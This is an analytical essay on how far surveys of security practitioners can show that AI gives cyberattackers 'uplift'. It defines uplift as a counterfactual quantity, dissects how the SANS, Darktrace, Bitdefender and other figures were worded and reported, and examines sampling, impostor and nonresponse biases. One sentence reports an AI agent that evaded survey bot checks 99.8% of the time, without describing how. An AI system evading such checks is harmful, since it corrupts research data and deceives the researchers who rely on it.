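# How far surveys of security professionals can be trusted as evidence that AI helps attackers

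## What these surveys measure and what uplift means

Security companies, training institutes and industry bodies regularly survey security professionals, and many of these surveys now include questions about attackers who use AI. These practitioner perception surveys record what respondents believe, fear or say they have experienced. Risk assessors in governments and AI companies need to know uplift, which is the difference between what attackers achieve with AI and what the same attackers would have achieved without it. People often quote the survey results as if they measured uplift.

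A typical headline figure comes from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 78% of organisations had "confirmed or suspected" AI-enabled attacks in the past year. In the broad sense, an AI-enabled attack is one in which the attacker used AI at any stage, from choosing the victim to writing the ransom note. The figure doesn't support the report's claim, a few pages earlier, that adversarial AI is "already inside 78% of organizations", because a phishing email caught by the spam filter also counts as an attack the organisation observed. The list of "AI-enabled attack techniques" that SANS offered its respondents also includes attacks on AI models, where the AI belongs to the victim and the attacker may not have used any.

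Even if every respondent is right, the 78% figure shows less than it seems to, because it is a share of organisations, not a share of attacks. Suppose that only one attack in 1,000 involves AI, that each organisation faces 1,500 attacks a year, and that staff recognise every AI-enabled one. The chance that an organisation gets through the year without an AI-enabled attack is 0.999 to the power of 1,500, or about 22%. The other 78% would truthfully report one, even though 99.9% of attacks did not involve AI. These inputs are invented and the real share of attacks involving AI may be far higher, but the 78% figure is equally consistent with a low or a high share.

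### The definition of uplift

Uplift is a counterfactual quantity: it compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise.

U = E[harm with AI] − E[harm without AI]

Harm has to be measured in some unit, which could be breaches, dollars or deaths, and the choice affects which outcome counts as worse. Twenty extra breaches at small shops that lose $10,000 each are worse than one extra breach at a hospital that loses $5 million if the unit is breaches, but in dollars they total only $200,000. E stands for expected value, the average over all the ways a year could go, weighted by likelihood. A few very large attacks can account for most of a year's losses, so one quiet year is weak evidence that U is small.

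"Harm with AI" is the harm attackers do in the world as it is, where some of them use AI and some don't. "Harm without AI" is the harm the same attackers would do to the same targets over the same period if they lost their AI tools and nothing else changed. They would still have search engines, stolen passwords and ready-made hacking kits. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built an early framework for AI misuse around this point in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask analysts to set out the existing risk and defences before looking for "marginal risk", the risk that the model adds. Defenders keep their own AI in both cases, because otherwise the comparison would mix the attackers' gain from AI with the defenders' loss of theirs.

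U can be zero or negative. For example, an attacker who trusts a chatbot's broken code may do worse than one who borrowed a working tool. Because the word "uplift" implies a gain, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the neutral term "treatment effect". Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, also call the label "human uplift study" a misnomer. Organisations use the word differently, too. According to the *Principles and Guidelines*, OpenAI has used "uplift" for the change in performance from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no human attacker.

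*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it, whereas the formula above subtracts one from the other. A ratio has no units, so it can be compared across very different tasks. It goes to infinity when AI enables someone to do something they could not do before, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that calls for the highest scrutiny. For a risk assessment, though, a ratio doesn't show the amount of harm. An increase from 1 breach to 5 is a ratio of 5 but a difference of 4, while an increase from 1,000 breaches to 1,200 is a ratio of only 1.2 but a difference of 200.

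Whichever form of U one prefers, nobody can observe both of the outcomes it compares, because the same gang cannot attack the same hospital in the same week both with a chatbot and without one. Every estimate of U therefore relies on a substitute for the missing outcome, such as a comparison group, an earlier period or an expert's judgement. These substitutes are getting harder to find. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described shifting baselines as a recurring problem, because once AI is built into everyday software, it is no longer obvious what "without AI" means.

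Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model the expected harm from a given type of attack with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In the simplest version, these are multiplied together. For example, if 100 attackers make 10 attempts each, succeed 5% of the time and do $100,000 of damage per success, they succeed 50 times and do $5 million of harm. If AI lets each of them make 15 attempts and succeed 6% of the time, they succeed 90 times and do $9 million of harm, so U is $4 million. Harm rises by 80% because the 50% increase in attempts and the 20% increase in the success rate multiply.

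The rise from 5% to 6% is small because most attacks need several things to go right. Suppose an attack has three stages, and the attacker gets through them 50%, 40% and 25% of the time. The whole attack then works 5% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25). If AI writes a better phishing email and raises the first stage from 50% to 60%, the whole attack works 6% of the time. Even after a large improvement in one skill, the attacker can still get stuck at the same later stage as before.

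Murray and colleagues distinguish "efficacy uplift" (attempts succeed more often), "volume uplift" (attackers launch more of them) and "target uplift" (attackers can go after larger, richer or better-defended victims). Their calculation assumes that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI. That is sensible for estimating how bad things could get with a given model, but it doesn't measure how much worse things have got so far, when only some attackers have adopted AI.

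### From a survey answer to extra harm

Six things lie along the path from a security professional's opinion to uplift:

1. concern about AI
2. belief that attackers use it
3. a report of having been attacked with it
4. actual use by the attacker
5. extra success or scale caused by that use
6. extra harm

Any of these can be present without the one after it. The common survey questions all stop in the first half of the list.

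| Common question | Where the answer stops |
|---|---|
| Which AI threats worry you most? | Concern |
| Do you think attackers are using AI? | Belief that attackers use it |
| Is AI making attacks more successful? | Belief, though the belief is about extra success |
| Has your organisation faced an AI-enabled attack? | A report of having been attacked |
| Are AI-enabled threats having a significant impact on you? | A report, with the kind of impact left open |

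Concern is the weakest of these, because it can rise or fall while attacks increase. In the SANS survey, the share of respondents concerned about AI-powered phishing fell from 83% in 2025 to 66% in 2026. Bromiley suggests that the threat had become routine, and that teams that deal with AI phishing every week answer a question about worries differently from teams still preparing for it. That may be right, but if either a rise or a fall in concern can be read as a sign of more attacks, concern is a poor measure of them.

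The belief that attackers use AI has a different weakness, which is that one attacker with a chatbot is enough to make it true. In the same survey, 95% of respondents held this belief, and they were surely right. Respondents were also asked the more informative question of how much attackers use AI, and 58% answered "significantly". That is still an opinion about attackers in general, most of whom the respondent will never encounter.

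A report of an attack at least concerns something that happened to the respondent's own organisation, but someone still has to judge whether the attacker used AI. This judgement, called AI attribution, may have to be made without direct proof. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026), for example, Bromiley describes an incident of his own as "suspected" because his team's only evidence was the style of the scripts and the attacker's speed. Besides mistakenly attributing attacks to AI, people can miss AI use that leaves no sign.

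Some questions appear to measure uplift but don't. Darktrace, a company that sells AI-based security products, surveyed more than 1,500 security professionals for its *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), and 87% agreed that AI is significantly increasing the "sophistication and success rate of malware". Respondents can't know whether AI has raised the success rate, because they can't see how often the same malware authors would have succeeded without it. The question also combines two claims, so someone who thinks malware has become more sophisticated but no more successful has no good way to answer.

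"Impact" is also ambiguous. In the Darktrace survey, 73% said AI-powered threats were having a significant impact on their organisation, and 92% agreed that such threats were forcing them to upgrade their defences. Some of the impact may therefore be higher security spending. That is a real cost, but an organisation can take it on because of attacks it expects, before attackers do anything more. Headlines can also stray from what a survey asked. According to the title of the article reporting these results, 87% of security professionals "are Seeing More AI-Driven Threats". The two items in the article that reached 87% are about the quality of malware and the security team's workload, and neither measures the number of threats seen.

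Researchers could improve the questionnaire by asking whether each attack used AI and whether it succeeded, then comparing the success rates of attacks with and without AI. The comparison could still mislead. If the most skilled gangs adopt AI first, AI-enabled attacks will succeed more often even when the AI contributes nothing. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore limits one-off surveys to claims about correlation.

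Showing that AI use makes attackers more successful is hard with any kind of evidence, not only surveys. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions about each type of cyberattack: whether the activity is increasing, whether attackers have used AI for it, and whether AI contributed to the increase. An attack type can become more common, and attackers can use AI for it, without AI having contributed to the increase. Recorded attacks can also rise because defenders have become better at detecting them.

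### Why prevalence is not uplift

In the following two invented cases, the attribution problem has been solved and a survey reports exactly how many attacks used AI.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacks that use AI | 800 | 50 |
| AI-enabled attacks that succeed | 50 | 25 |
| Successes among those same attacks without AI | 50 | 5 |
| Prevalence of AI use | 80% | 5% |
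| Uplift, in breaches | 0 | 20 |

In case A, nearly all attackers use AI, but it makes no difference to the victims. Perhaps the attackers have a chatbot write the emails they used to write themselves, and the emails work about as well as before. In case B, few attackers use AI, but it raises their success rate from 10% to 50%, and 20 organisations suffer a breach they would otherwise have escaped. A survey would make case A look sixteen times as alarming, even though all of the added harm is in case B. Attacks that don't use AI can be left out of the comparison because AI doesn't change their outcomes.

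If the number of attacks is fixed, the uplift in breaches is the number of AI-enabled attacks multiplied by the increase in their chance of success. That is 800 × 0 = 0 in case A and 50 × 0.4 = 20 in case B. The perfect survey measures the number of AI-enabled attacks but not the increase in their chance of success.

The survey figure is even less informative if AI changes the number of attacks. Suppose AI saves the attackers in case A so much time that they would have launched only 400 of their 800 attacks without it. At the same success rate of one in sixteen, those 400 attacks would have produced 25 breaches instead of 50. Uplift is now 25 breaches, more than in case B, but the survey result is still 80%.

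Prevalence can set an upper limit on uplift. If no attacker uses AI, there is no uplift. Leaving aside any time that AI frees up for other attacks, the number of extra breaches cannot exceed the number of AI-enabled attacks that succeed, which is 50 in case A and 25 in case B. But calculating that limit requires knowing which attacks succeeded, and a prevalence figure alone doesn't include that information.

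### The kinds of evidence

Surveys quickly collect defenders' beliefs and recollections across many organisations. Incident data are records of attacks and losses kept by investigators, insurers, police and regulators, or held in public databases. In misuse reports, AI developers describe people they have caught using their models for attacks. In threat-intelligence reports, security companies and government agencies similarly describe the attackers they observe. In a red-team study, people or AI systems play the attacker under agreed conditions, although AI developers often use "red-teaming" more narrowly, for attempts to make a model produce harmful output. A controlled trial assigns people, usually at random, to work with or without AI and compares the results. The group without AI provides an estimate of how the AI users would have performed without it, which nobody can observe in real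 attacks.

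## What security professionals report about AI-enabled attacks

Headlines reported that a quarter of security chiefs had faced an AI-generated attack by mid-2025, and that 87% of security professionals were seeing more AI-driven threats by early 2026. The two groups answered different questions, so comparing the figures doesn't show how fast the problem is growing. Most of the surveys that people quote on this subject are hard to compare for the same reason.

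The security companies Darktrace, Bitdefender and LevelBlue produced three of the seven surveys in the table below. Bitdefender, best known for antivirus software, publishes an annual report whose Polish edition is *Ocena stanu cyberbezpieczeństwa 2026* (2026). LevelBlue manages security for other companies, and its results appear in SecurityBrief's *CIOs brace for AI-led cyber attacks but feel unready* (2026). Team8, a venture capital firm that invests in security start-ups, produced *AI, Risk, and the Road Ahead* (2025). SANS and the technical publisher O'Reilly both sell training. O'Reilly released *The State of AI Security* by Loukides (2026) in October 2026, and Markovic (2026) reports its figures in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*. The consulting firm PwC surveyed a wider group of business leaders, and Muncaster (2026) covers the results in *AI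 Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*.

| Survey | Run or paid for by | Respondents | Fieldwork | Item as published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team8 | Team8 | Over 110 security chiefs | Published July 2025 | Experienced an "AI-generated attack" in the past year | One in four |
| LevelBlue, in SecurityBrief | LevelBlue | Chief information officers (CIOs), number not given | Published February 2026 | AI-powered attacks are likely within 12 months | 51% |
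| PwC, in Muncaster | PwC | 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries | Published October 2026 | "Adversarial AI attacks" are the biggest gap in preparedness | 52% |
| O'Reilly, in Markovic | O'Reilly | 209 security professionals | September 2026 | Encountered AI-generated phishing in the past year | 55% |
| Bitdefender | Bitdefender, using the polling firm Censuswide | 1,201 IT and security professionals in six countries | April to June 2026 | Organisation experienced social engineering that, in the respondent's opinion, used AI | 59.2% |
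| SANS, by Bromiley | SANS, with the security company Backslash as sponsor | 536 IT and security professionals | Published July 2026 | Organisation had confirmed or suspected AI-enabled attacks; attackers are using AI | 78%; 95% |
| Darktrace | Darktrace, with the research firm AimPoint Group | 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries | October to November 2025 | AI is making malware more sophisticated and successful; AI is increasing the threats that need attention | 87%; 87% |

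Social engineering means tricking people into handing over access or money, and phishing is its most common form.

The table gives the published wording of each item, which isn't always the wording of the survey question. For example, SANS published the question behind its list of attack techniques ("What AI-enabled attack techniques have you observed or experienced?") but not the one behind the 78%. Small changes in a question's wording can change these numbers a lot.

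### Five types of question

The survey questions fall into five types: worry, expectation, belief about attackers in general, suspected experience and confirmed experience. SANS asked all five types in one survey of practitioners, so its results show how much the type of question matters without comparing different samples.

| Type of question | Answer in the SANS survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about attackers in general | Attackers are using AI | 95% |
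| Experience, including suspected | The organisation had a confirmed or suspected AI-enabled attack | 78% |
| Worry | AI-powered phishing is a concern | 66% |
| Expectation | Autonomous AI will find and exploit vulnerabilities faster than humans | 52% |
| Confirmed experience | The organisation had a confirmed AI-enabled attack | 45% |

A headline about AI and cyberattacks could truthfully use any of these numbers, but the figure for belief is more than double the figure for confirmed experience. SANS's best-known number, 78%, combines the 45% who reported a confirmed attack with another 33% who only suspected one. Bromiley sets no standard for confirmation, so respondents decided for themselves what counted as confirmed.

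Answers vary most when surveys ask what respondents worry about. BCG, another consulting firm, reported that AI-powered attacks became the top concern of security chiefs in 2025, up 19 points in a year, while SANS recorded a 17-point fall in concern about AI phishing between 2025 and 2026. Two-thirds of SANS respondents were concerned about AI-powered phishing, while half of Darktrace's listed "hyper-personalized phishing" among their top concerns and only a quarter of O'Reilly's listed AI-generated phishing among theirs. These results can all be right, because someone can be concerned about a threat without ranking it near the top.

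The PwC figure probably doesn't belong in this collection. Bromiley uses "adversarial AI" to mean AI that attackers use, but according to Muncaster, the 52% in the PwC survey concerns threats to AI systems, such as a company's own chatbot. An attacker can trick a chatbot with a few typed sentences, without using AI to write them. Anyone who searches for statistics on "adversarial AI" will find both numbers and could easily think they measure the same thing.

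LevelBlue's result measures what CIOs expect, and it seems inconsistent with the SANS result. If 78% of organisations really had an AI-enabled attack within a year, nearly every CIO should think another one likely in the next 12 months. Only 51% did, fewer than the 56% who believed software supply chain attacks were imminent. The two surveys reached different people a few months apart, which may explain some of the difference. But the CIOs were probably also picturing something more serious than a phishing email written with AI's help, which the SANS definition would cover.

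Survey questions about beliefs get the most agreement when the claim is weakest. Nearly all respondents agree that attackers use AI, but far fewer think it helps attackers more than defenders (52.6% in the Bitdefender survey, and 69.7% of its respondents in the United States). The second question compares attackers with defenders, so it doesn't measure how much AI helps attackers. A respondent who thinks AI has made attackers far more dangerous could still answer no if they think it has helped defenders even more.

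Another Bitdefender result comes closer to what a risk assessor wants to know. Respondents gave their view of how new AI-enabled threats really are:

- 29.8% said AI strengthens and speeds up every stage of existing attacks.
- 26.8% said it improves social engineering, while malware and the exploitation of software flaws remain mostly traditional.
- 25.7% said it is a technological breakthrough that makes new kinds of malware and autonomous attacks possible.
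- 17.5% said AI-enabled attacks are mostly media hype.

These shares add up to 99.8%, so they appear to be the four answers to a single question. They are still opinions, but they show that security professionals disagree about how large AI's effect is. The 95% figure doesn't show this disagreement, because anyone in the first three groups would agree that attackers use AI, and so would many in the fourth.

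### Why reports of experience still disagree

Question type explains only part of the spread. Even among questions about experience, the answers range from one in four in Team8's survey to 78% in SANS's.

Part of the remaining gap exists because "AI attack" can mean many things. The results are closer when the questions are roughly the same: 44% of SANS respondents had observed or experienced AI-generated phishing, 55% of O'Reilly's had encountered it, and 59.2% of Bitdefender's reported social engineering that they believed used AI. The gap is much wider for malware, with 55.7% of Bitdefender respondents reporting attacks with AI-assisted malware but only 19% of SANS respondents reporting AI-generated malware. The samples differ, but "AI-assisted" is also a broader category than "AI-generated". It includes malware whose author asked a chatbot to fix one line of code, which few people would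 call AI-generated.

The share of respondents who report an AI-enabled attack can also rise when a survey covers more kinds of attack. Bitdefender's 59.2% covers only social engineering, while SANS's 78% covers any AI-enabled attack. Some of Bitdefender's respondents may have reported AI-assisted malware but not AI-driven social engineering, so the share who reported at least one of the two is at least 59.2% and could match or exceed the SANS figure.

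The same problem spoils comparisons over time. In Bitdefender's *Global Cybersecurity Professionals Cite Top Threats, Concerns, and Challenges* (2025), 63.3% of respondents believed their organisation had experienced an attack "involving some element of AI" in the past year. The 2026 figure of 59.2% covers only social engineering, so the two can't show whether attacks went up or down.

Team8's one in four, roughly 28 of 110 people, is the oldest result and comes from the smallest sample. It also refers to an "AI-generated attack", a phrase that strict respondents might apply only to attacks in which AI did most of the work. Team8 adds that the real number may be higher, because most AI-driven threats mimic human activity and are hard to detect. That is a fair point, but the same resemblance can also lead security staff to blame AI for something a human did.

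In the SANS survey, respondents ticked most of the listed techniques at surprisingly similar rates. Deepfakes, phishing, exploitation of vulnerabilities, attacks on AI models, automated reconnaissance and password guessing all fall between 39% and 45%, and only malware falls outside that range. The shares add up to 274%, so respondents ticked nearly three techniques each on average. Bromiley concludes that attackers are using AI across the whole life cycle of an attack. He could be right, but respondents who suspect AI in most of what they see and tick most of the boxes would also produce similar rates across techniques. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

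### Darktrace's 87%

Darktrace's web pages attach the 87% to different statements because two survey items both came out at 87%, as its chapter on threats shows. One is the item about more sophisticated and successful malware. In the other, respondents said that AI is significantly increasing "the number of threats requiring attention" from the security operations team. The Darktrace executive summary also prints 87% beside a third statement, about concern over AI agents in the workforce, but this looks like a captioning mistake because the same page gives 92% for the identical statement.

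So the figure covers both a question about more threats and one about better malware. Neither was about whether the respondent's own organisation had faced an AI-enabled attack, or how many. The item about the number of threats is closer to the headline, but it doesn't count AI-driven threats. A security team may have more to deal with because staff have connected AI tools to company data, or because a new detection product flags more events.

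Respondents who "agree" may also differ widely in how sure they are. When Darktrace asked whether organisations were inadequately prepared for AI-powered threats, respondents chose from four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no neutral option. 46% agreed, but only 9% agreed strongly. If the questions that drew 87% agreement used the same scale, that figure counts respondents who leaned slightly towards yes the same as those who were certain. Darktrace's threat chapter doesn't break down the 87% by strength of agreement.

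The wording of the 87% finding changed in small steps before it reached the headline. Respondents answered the questionnaire in October and November 2025. Darktrace's download page for the report stays close to the survey item, with 87% of security leaders saying that AI is increasing the number of threats that require attention. In April 2026, Darktrace published a blog post with a title in which 87% of security professionals "are seeing more AI-driven threats", which turned an opinion about AI's effect into something people had seen. The body of the post replaces the item about the number of threats with the one about the team's workload. On 1 September, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, republished the post under the same title.

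The blog post introduces its findings as coming from the survey, then reports that nearly 62% of organisations had experienced a deepfake attack. That figure does not appear in the survey's chapter on threats, so citing it as a result of this survey is unsafe without finding its source.

Reports of the survey's sample size also differ. Darktrace surveyed 1,540 people, most of them in leadership roles, according to its methodology page. Kiteworks, another security company, gives the number as more than 1,800 in *State of AI Cybersecurity in 2026* (2026), although it quotes percentages from Darktrace's 2026 edition. The larger number probably comes from an older edition, because TechRound gives nearly 1,800 respondents for Darktrace's 2024 report. The error makes almost no statistical difference, since even in a random sample the extra respondents would shrink the margin of error by no more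 than about a fifth of a percentage point. But it suggests that writers who repeat these figures don't always check them.

### How an opinion became a recorded incident

The rewording of Bitdefender's 59.2% figure was more serious, because it presented respondents' opinion as fact. In the full report, 59.2% of respondents said their organisation had experienced social engineering attacks that *in their opinion* used AI. Bitdefender's *AI Risks, Breach Suppression, and Data Sovereignty Emerge as Defining Themes* (2026), the press release for the same survey, says 59.2% "confirmed experiencing" such attacks, and calls this a strong signal that AI in cybercrime has gone from hype to reality. The trade press repeated the stronger wording, for example in SC Media's *Cybersecurity professionals cite agentic AI, LLMs, and cloud infrastructure breaches*. The company's press release a year earlier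 had used the more accurate word "believe".

Other journalists have made the same change on their own. Team8 wrote that one in four security chiefs "report experiencing" an AI-generated attack, and Quinn's *Security Budgets Stagnate as AI Threats Multiply* described this as a "confirmed AI-driven attack". But Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* kept "confirmed or suspected" when it reported the SANS figure.

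Bitdefender's figure also appears in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor gathers news reports about harm from AI and sorts them with the help of AI-generated text. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026) is an entry based on the Bitdefender survey. The monitor classified it as an "AI incident" on the grounds that 59.2% of respondents had experienced AI-driven attacks, indicating "realized harm". OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Target Majority of Organizations, Study Finds* (2026), added in August, is a second entry based on the same survey.

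Neither entry is based on a specific attack. A researcher who counts entries in the monitor would count this survey as two incidents. Worse, someone checking the survey against supposedly independent incident data might find the survey's own result there and conclude that the two sources agree.

### What professionals fear, plan and buy

The surveys are direct evidence of what worries security professionals and what their organisations are about to buy, at least for those who answered. They are less reliable on whether an attacker used AI, because respondents may not know.

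Security professionals often worry more about how their own colleagues use AI than about attackers. In O'Reilly's survey, 49% of respondents put data leaking through commercial AI tools among their main concerns, and 49% named staff who trust unchecked AI output. Only about a quarter named AI-generated phishing, even though it was the AI-enabled attack respondents encountered most often. Markovic reports that Mike Loukides suspects people have got used to phishing, since employees get regular training on it and filters catch many of the emails. Respondents had reason to worry about their colleagues, since over half said that co-workers at least occasionally put sensitive data into unapproved AI tools.

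In security companies' own surveys, too, worry about "AI risk" includes worry about companies' own use of AI, so a rise in it can't be read as a rise in worry about attackers with AI. When Bitdefender asked which AI scenarios posed an extreme risk, 23% chose attackers who use AI to create self-modifying malware, and the same share chose employees who disclose confidential data to public chatbots. Team8's headline that AI risk is the top security priority rests largely on concerns about companies' own AI, the most urgent of which were securing AI agents (37%) and securing employees' use of AI tools (36%).

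Widespread fears can also differ from what specialists see. AI-enhanced malware topped the list of attack methods that respondents to Bitdefender's survey considered a threat to their organisation. Martin Zugec, a technical director at the company, calls it the most overrated threat. Bitdefender had documented the hacking group APT36 producing AI-generated malware practically every day, and Zugec found none of it particularly innovative. He thinks AI has improved average attacks but not the best malware.

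On Bitdefender's blog, Sussman (2026) argues in *2026 Cybersecurity Assessment* that anxiety about AI distracts some organisations from more common methods of attack. Bitdefender's researchers found that 84% of high-severity attacks abused legitimate tools already present on the victim's systems, but only one in five survey respondents ranked such attacks among their top three threats. An attacker can abuse legitimate tools and use AI in the same attack, which weakens this comparison. Still, the warning against worrying too much about AI is notable because Bitdefender sells protection against AI-enabled attacks.

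The figures on spending and adoption are less ambiguous. In the PwC survey, 84% of security and finance chiefs expected their cybersecurity budgets to rise, and 58% of respondents called AI a top-five priority for that budget. Among LevelBlue's CIOs, 70% were deploying generative AI to counter more sophisticated social engineering. Kiteworks reports that adding AI-powered security tools was the top priority for the coming year in the Darktrace survey, at 65%. In the SANS survey, the share of practitioners whose organisations use AI for security rose from 50% to 78% in a year. These figures are useful market research for companies that sell such tools, and they are probably the most dependable information in these reports.

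Security teams can spend money on AI without defending specifically against attackers who use it. SANS asked 57 senior security leaders a separate set of questions, and 95% believed that attackers were already using AI. Over the past year, 63% had shifted their priorities towards using AI for defence, and only 16%, about nine people, towards protecting against AI-enabled threats. Bromiley treats this as a worrying gap. The practitioners' answers suggest that ordinary defences also work against attackers with AI, which would be a less worrying explanation. Asked which three defences had proved most effective against AI threats, 48% of practitioners chose software that looks for unusual behaviour, 45% chose staff training, and only 23% chose security controls designed specifically for AI.

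## Who answers the surveys and who pays for them

Every percentage in the previous section is a share of the people who answered. It describes security professionals in general only if the respondents work in security and resemble those who didn't answer. Someone also paid for each survey and decided which results to publish.

### How a commissioned survey is made

A security company that wants a survey usually hires a research firm. The firm usually finds respondents through an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, typically for a small reward. *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help*, a guide from the US polling firm SSRS, describes all opt-in samples as openly recruited, meaning that anyone with internet access can volunteer.

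Panel members who click on an invitation first answer screening questions about whether they work in IT security, how many people their company employs and whether they have a say in what it buys. People who give the wrong answers go no further and usually earn little or nothing. The research firm also sets quotas, such as 200 people in each of six countries, and closes the survey when it has filled them. The sponsor then publishes the number of respondents, but rarely the response rate. A response rate is hard to define for an opt-in panel, because nobody knows how many people saw the advertisement for the panel and ignored it.

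The alternative is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of being chosen. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, draws home addresses at random and contacts people by post, so people can't sign themselves up. Nobody has a similar list of the world's security professionals, but there are lists of businesses, and the UK government's breaches survey draws its sample from one.

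Quotas make a sample match the population on things like country and company size, but not on experience of attacks, because the right proportion is what the survey is meant to measure. Country quotas can also affect the overall result, because a "global" percentage depends partly on how many people the sponsor chose to ask in each country. In the Bitdefender survey, 52.6% of all respondents thought AI helps attackers more than defenders, but 69.7% of Americans did. If Americans were a sixth of the sample, the other five countries averaged about 49%, and a sample that was half American would have produced about 59%.

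These reports also tend to ignore the difference between the share of people who report an attack and the share of organisations attacked. Suppose one bank employs 50 security staff, 50 small firms employ one each, and an AI-enabled attack hits only the bank. If all 100 people answer a survey, 50% will truthfully say that their organisation faced an AI-enabled attack, although only one of the 51 organisations (2%) did. Large organisations have more security staff and are probably attacked more often, so a survey of individuals will tend to overstate the share of organisations attacked unless someone corrects for this.

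### Impostors and people who always say yes

Respondents have to say yes to screening questions to get paid, which gives them a reason to lie. Pew methodologist Andrew Mercer tested how often people do so. In November 2024, Pew surveyed 11,114 American adults from opt-in sources and included four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Mercer (2026) reports in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that 6% said they used a social media platform that Pew had made up, 9% said they had received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, 8% said they had served on a rare type of icebreaker, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. In total, 18% said yes to at least one.

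Some respondents say yes to most yes/no questions. In the same survey, 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 other such questions. An earlier Pew study with a similar test found that 8% of respondents in opt-in samples did this, compared with 1% to 2% in panels recruited by random sampling.

If 7% of a sample always say yes, a true result of 40% rises only to 44%. The error is much larger when a survey screens for security professionals, because the screening question admits everyone who always says yes and removes most of the honest respondents. In a panel of 10,000 people, 700 would say yes to everything. If 5% of the other 9,300 work in security, the screening question would admit those 465 people along with the 700, so 60% of the 1,165 people admitted would be ones who always say yes. If 40% of the 465 honest professionals have faced an AI-enabled attack, the survey will report 76%.

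Chandler and Paolacci (2017) warn in *Lie for a Dime* that when researchers recruit a rare group, impostors can account for a large proportion of the responses, even if most people answer the screening questions honestly. My calculation for a panel of 10,000 is close to a worst case, however, because many panel companies record members' jobs in advance and invite only those who seem to qualify.

Lying about eligibility doesn't always distort later answers. In a University of Pennsylvania study described in Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie*, between 10% and 23% of participants misled researchers about their flu vaccination to get into a paid survey. Penn LDI's *Payment, Lying and Research Eligibility* reports that the researchers found no sign that this changed answers to later questions. But those participants still had real opinions about health to give, whereas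 someone who lies about working in security has to invent the employer's attack history they report.

Checking identities failed to screen out bogus respondents in Mercer's test. When Pew kept only the respondents it could match to a voter file, the share who said yes to 10 or more questions rose from 7% to 12%, because honest people had often refused to give their names and addresses and many bogus respondents had supplied details that matched a real voter. The four trap questions worked much better and cut the share to 1%. A security survey could easily copy them by adding an invented attack technique to its list. This would especially help the SANS survey, where respondents ticked six of the seven techniques at nearly the same rate.

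In the worst cases, survey responses are fake. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*, US prosecutors charged eight people in April 2025 over a scheme to sell $10 million of fraudulent survey data through two research firms, Op4G and Slice. The office's later press release, *Third Man Pleads Guilty*, records a guilty plea to conspiracy. The indictment covers data sold between 2014 and 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026). The psychologist David Victorson had first used Op4G more than a decade before the indictment, and was preparing papers for submission when a colleague sent him the news. A marketing department could probably miss such fraud too. Faking respondents has also become easier. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely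 Breaks the Online Surveys* reports that an AI agent built by a Dartmouth researcher evaded survey bot checks 99.8% of the time.

### Who doesn't answer

A survey can be badly wrong because of who doesn't answer, even if every respondent is genuine and truthful. Suppose a research firm invites 10,000 companies, and 2,000 of them (20%) have faced an AI-enabled attack. The attacked companies are more interested in the subject, so 10% of them answer, compared with 4% of the rest. About 38% of the respondents (200 of 520) would then report an attack, nearly double the true rate.

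| | Invited | Response rate | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Not attacked | 8,000 | 4% | 320 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5.2% | 520 |

In the survey, 38% of companies (200 of 520) reported an AI-enabled attack, nearly double the true figure, although nobody lied or made a mistake. The usual margin of error for 520 answers is about 4 percentage points either way, which gives a range of 34% to 43% and excludes the true figure. The margin covers only chance variation in a random sample, so a larger survey with the same response rates would give a narrower range around roughly the same wrong figure.

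Surveys can also understate the share of companies attacked, because lawyers may tell staff at a recently breached company not to discuss the breach. If the two response rates were swapped, the survey would collect 80 answers from attacked companies and 800 from the others, and the reported share would be 9%. Without assumptions about the 9,480 companies that didn't answer, the original 200 reports of an attack are compatible with any true share of attacked companies from 2% to 97%.

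The general rule is easiest to state in odds, the number of attacked companies for each company not attacked:

reported odds = true odds × (response rate of attacked ÷ response rate of the rest)

In the example, the true odds are 2,000 to 8,000, or 0.25. Attacked companies are 2.5 times as likely to answer, so the reported odds are 0.625, or a rate of 38%. The Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, give a simpler version that multiplies the rate itself by 2.5. It works well for rare crimes, but here it would give 50%, so it doesn't suit surveys in which a large share of respondents report an attack.

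Florêncio and Herley think this bias explains why a 2007 survey by the research company Gartner found about ten times as many phishing victims as estimates that didn't use surveys. Direct evidence on whether victims are keener to answer is more mixed. Reep-van den Bergh and Junger (2018), in *Victims of cybercrime in Europe*, cite research in which victims of online shopping fraud who had gone to the police answered a crime survey more often than non-victims, but victims of other computer crime, mainly hacking, did not. Other research they cite found that cybercrime victims answered sooner or needed fewer reminders. This is a concern for panel surveys that close as soon as their quotas are full, because most of their answers will come from people who respond quickly. However, these studies asked members of the public about their own experience, and security managers describing their employer's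 may behave differently.

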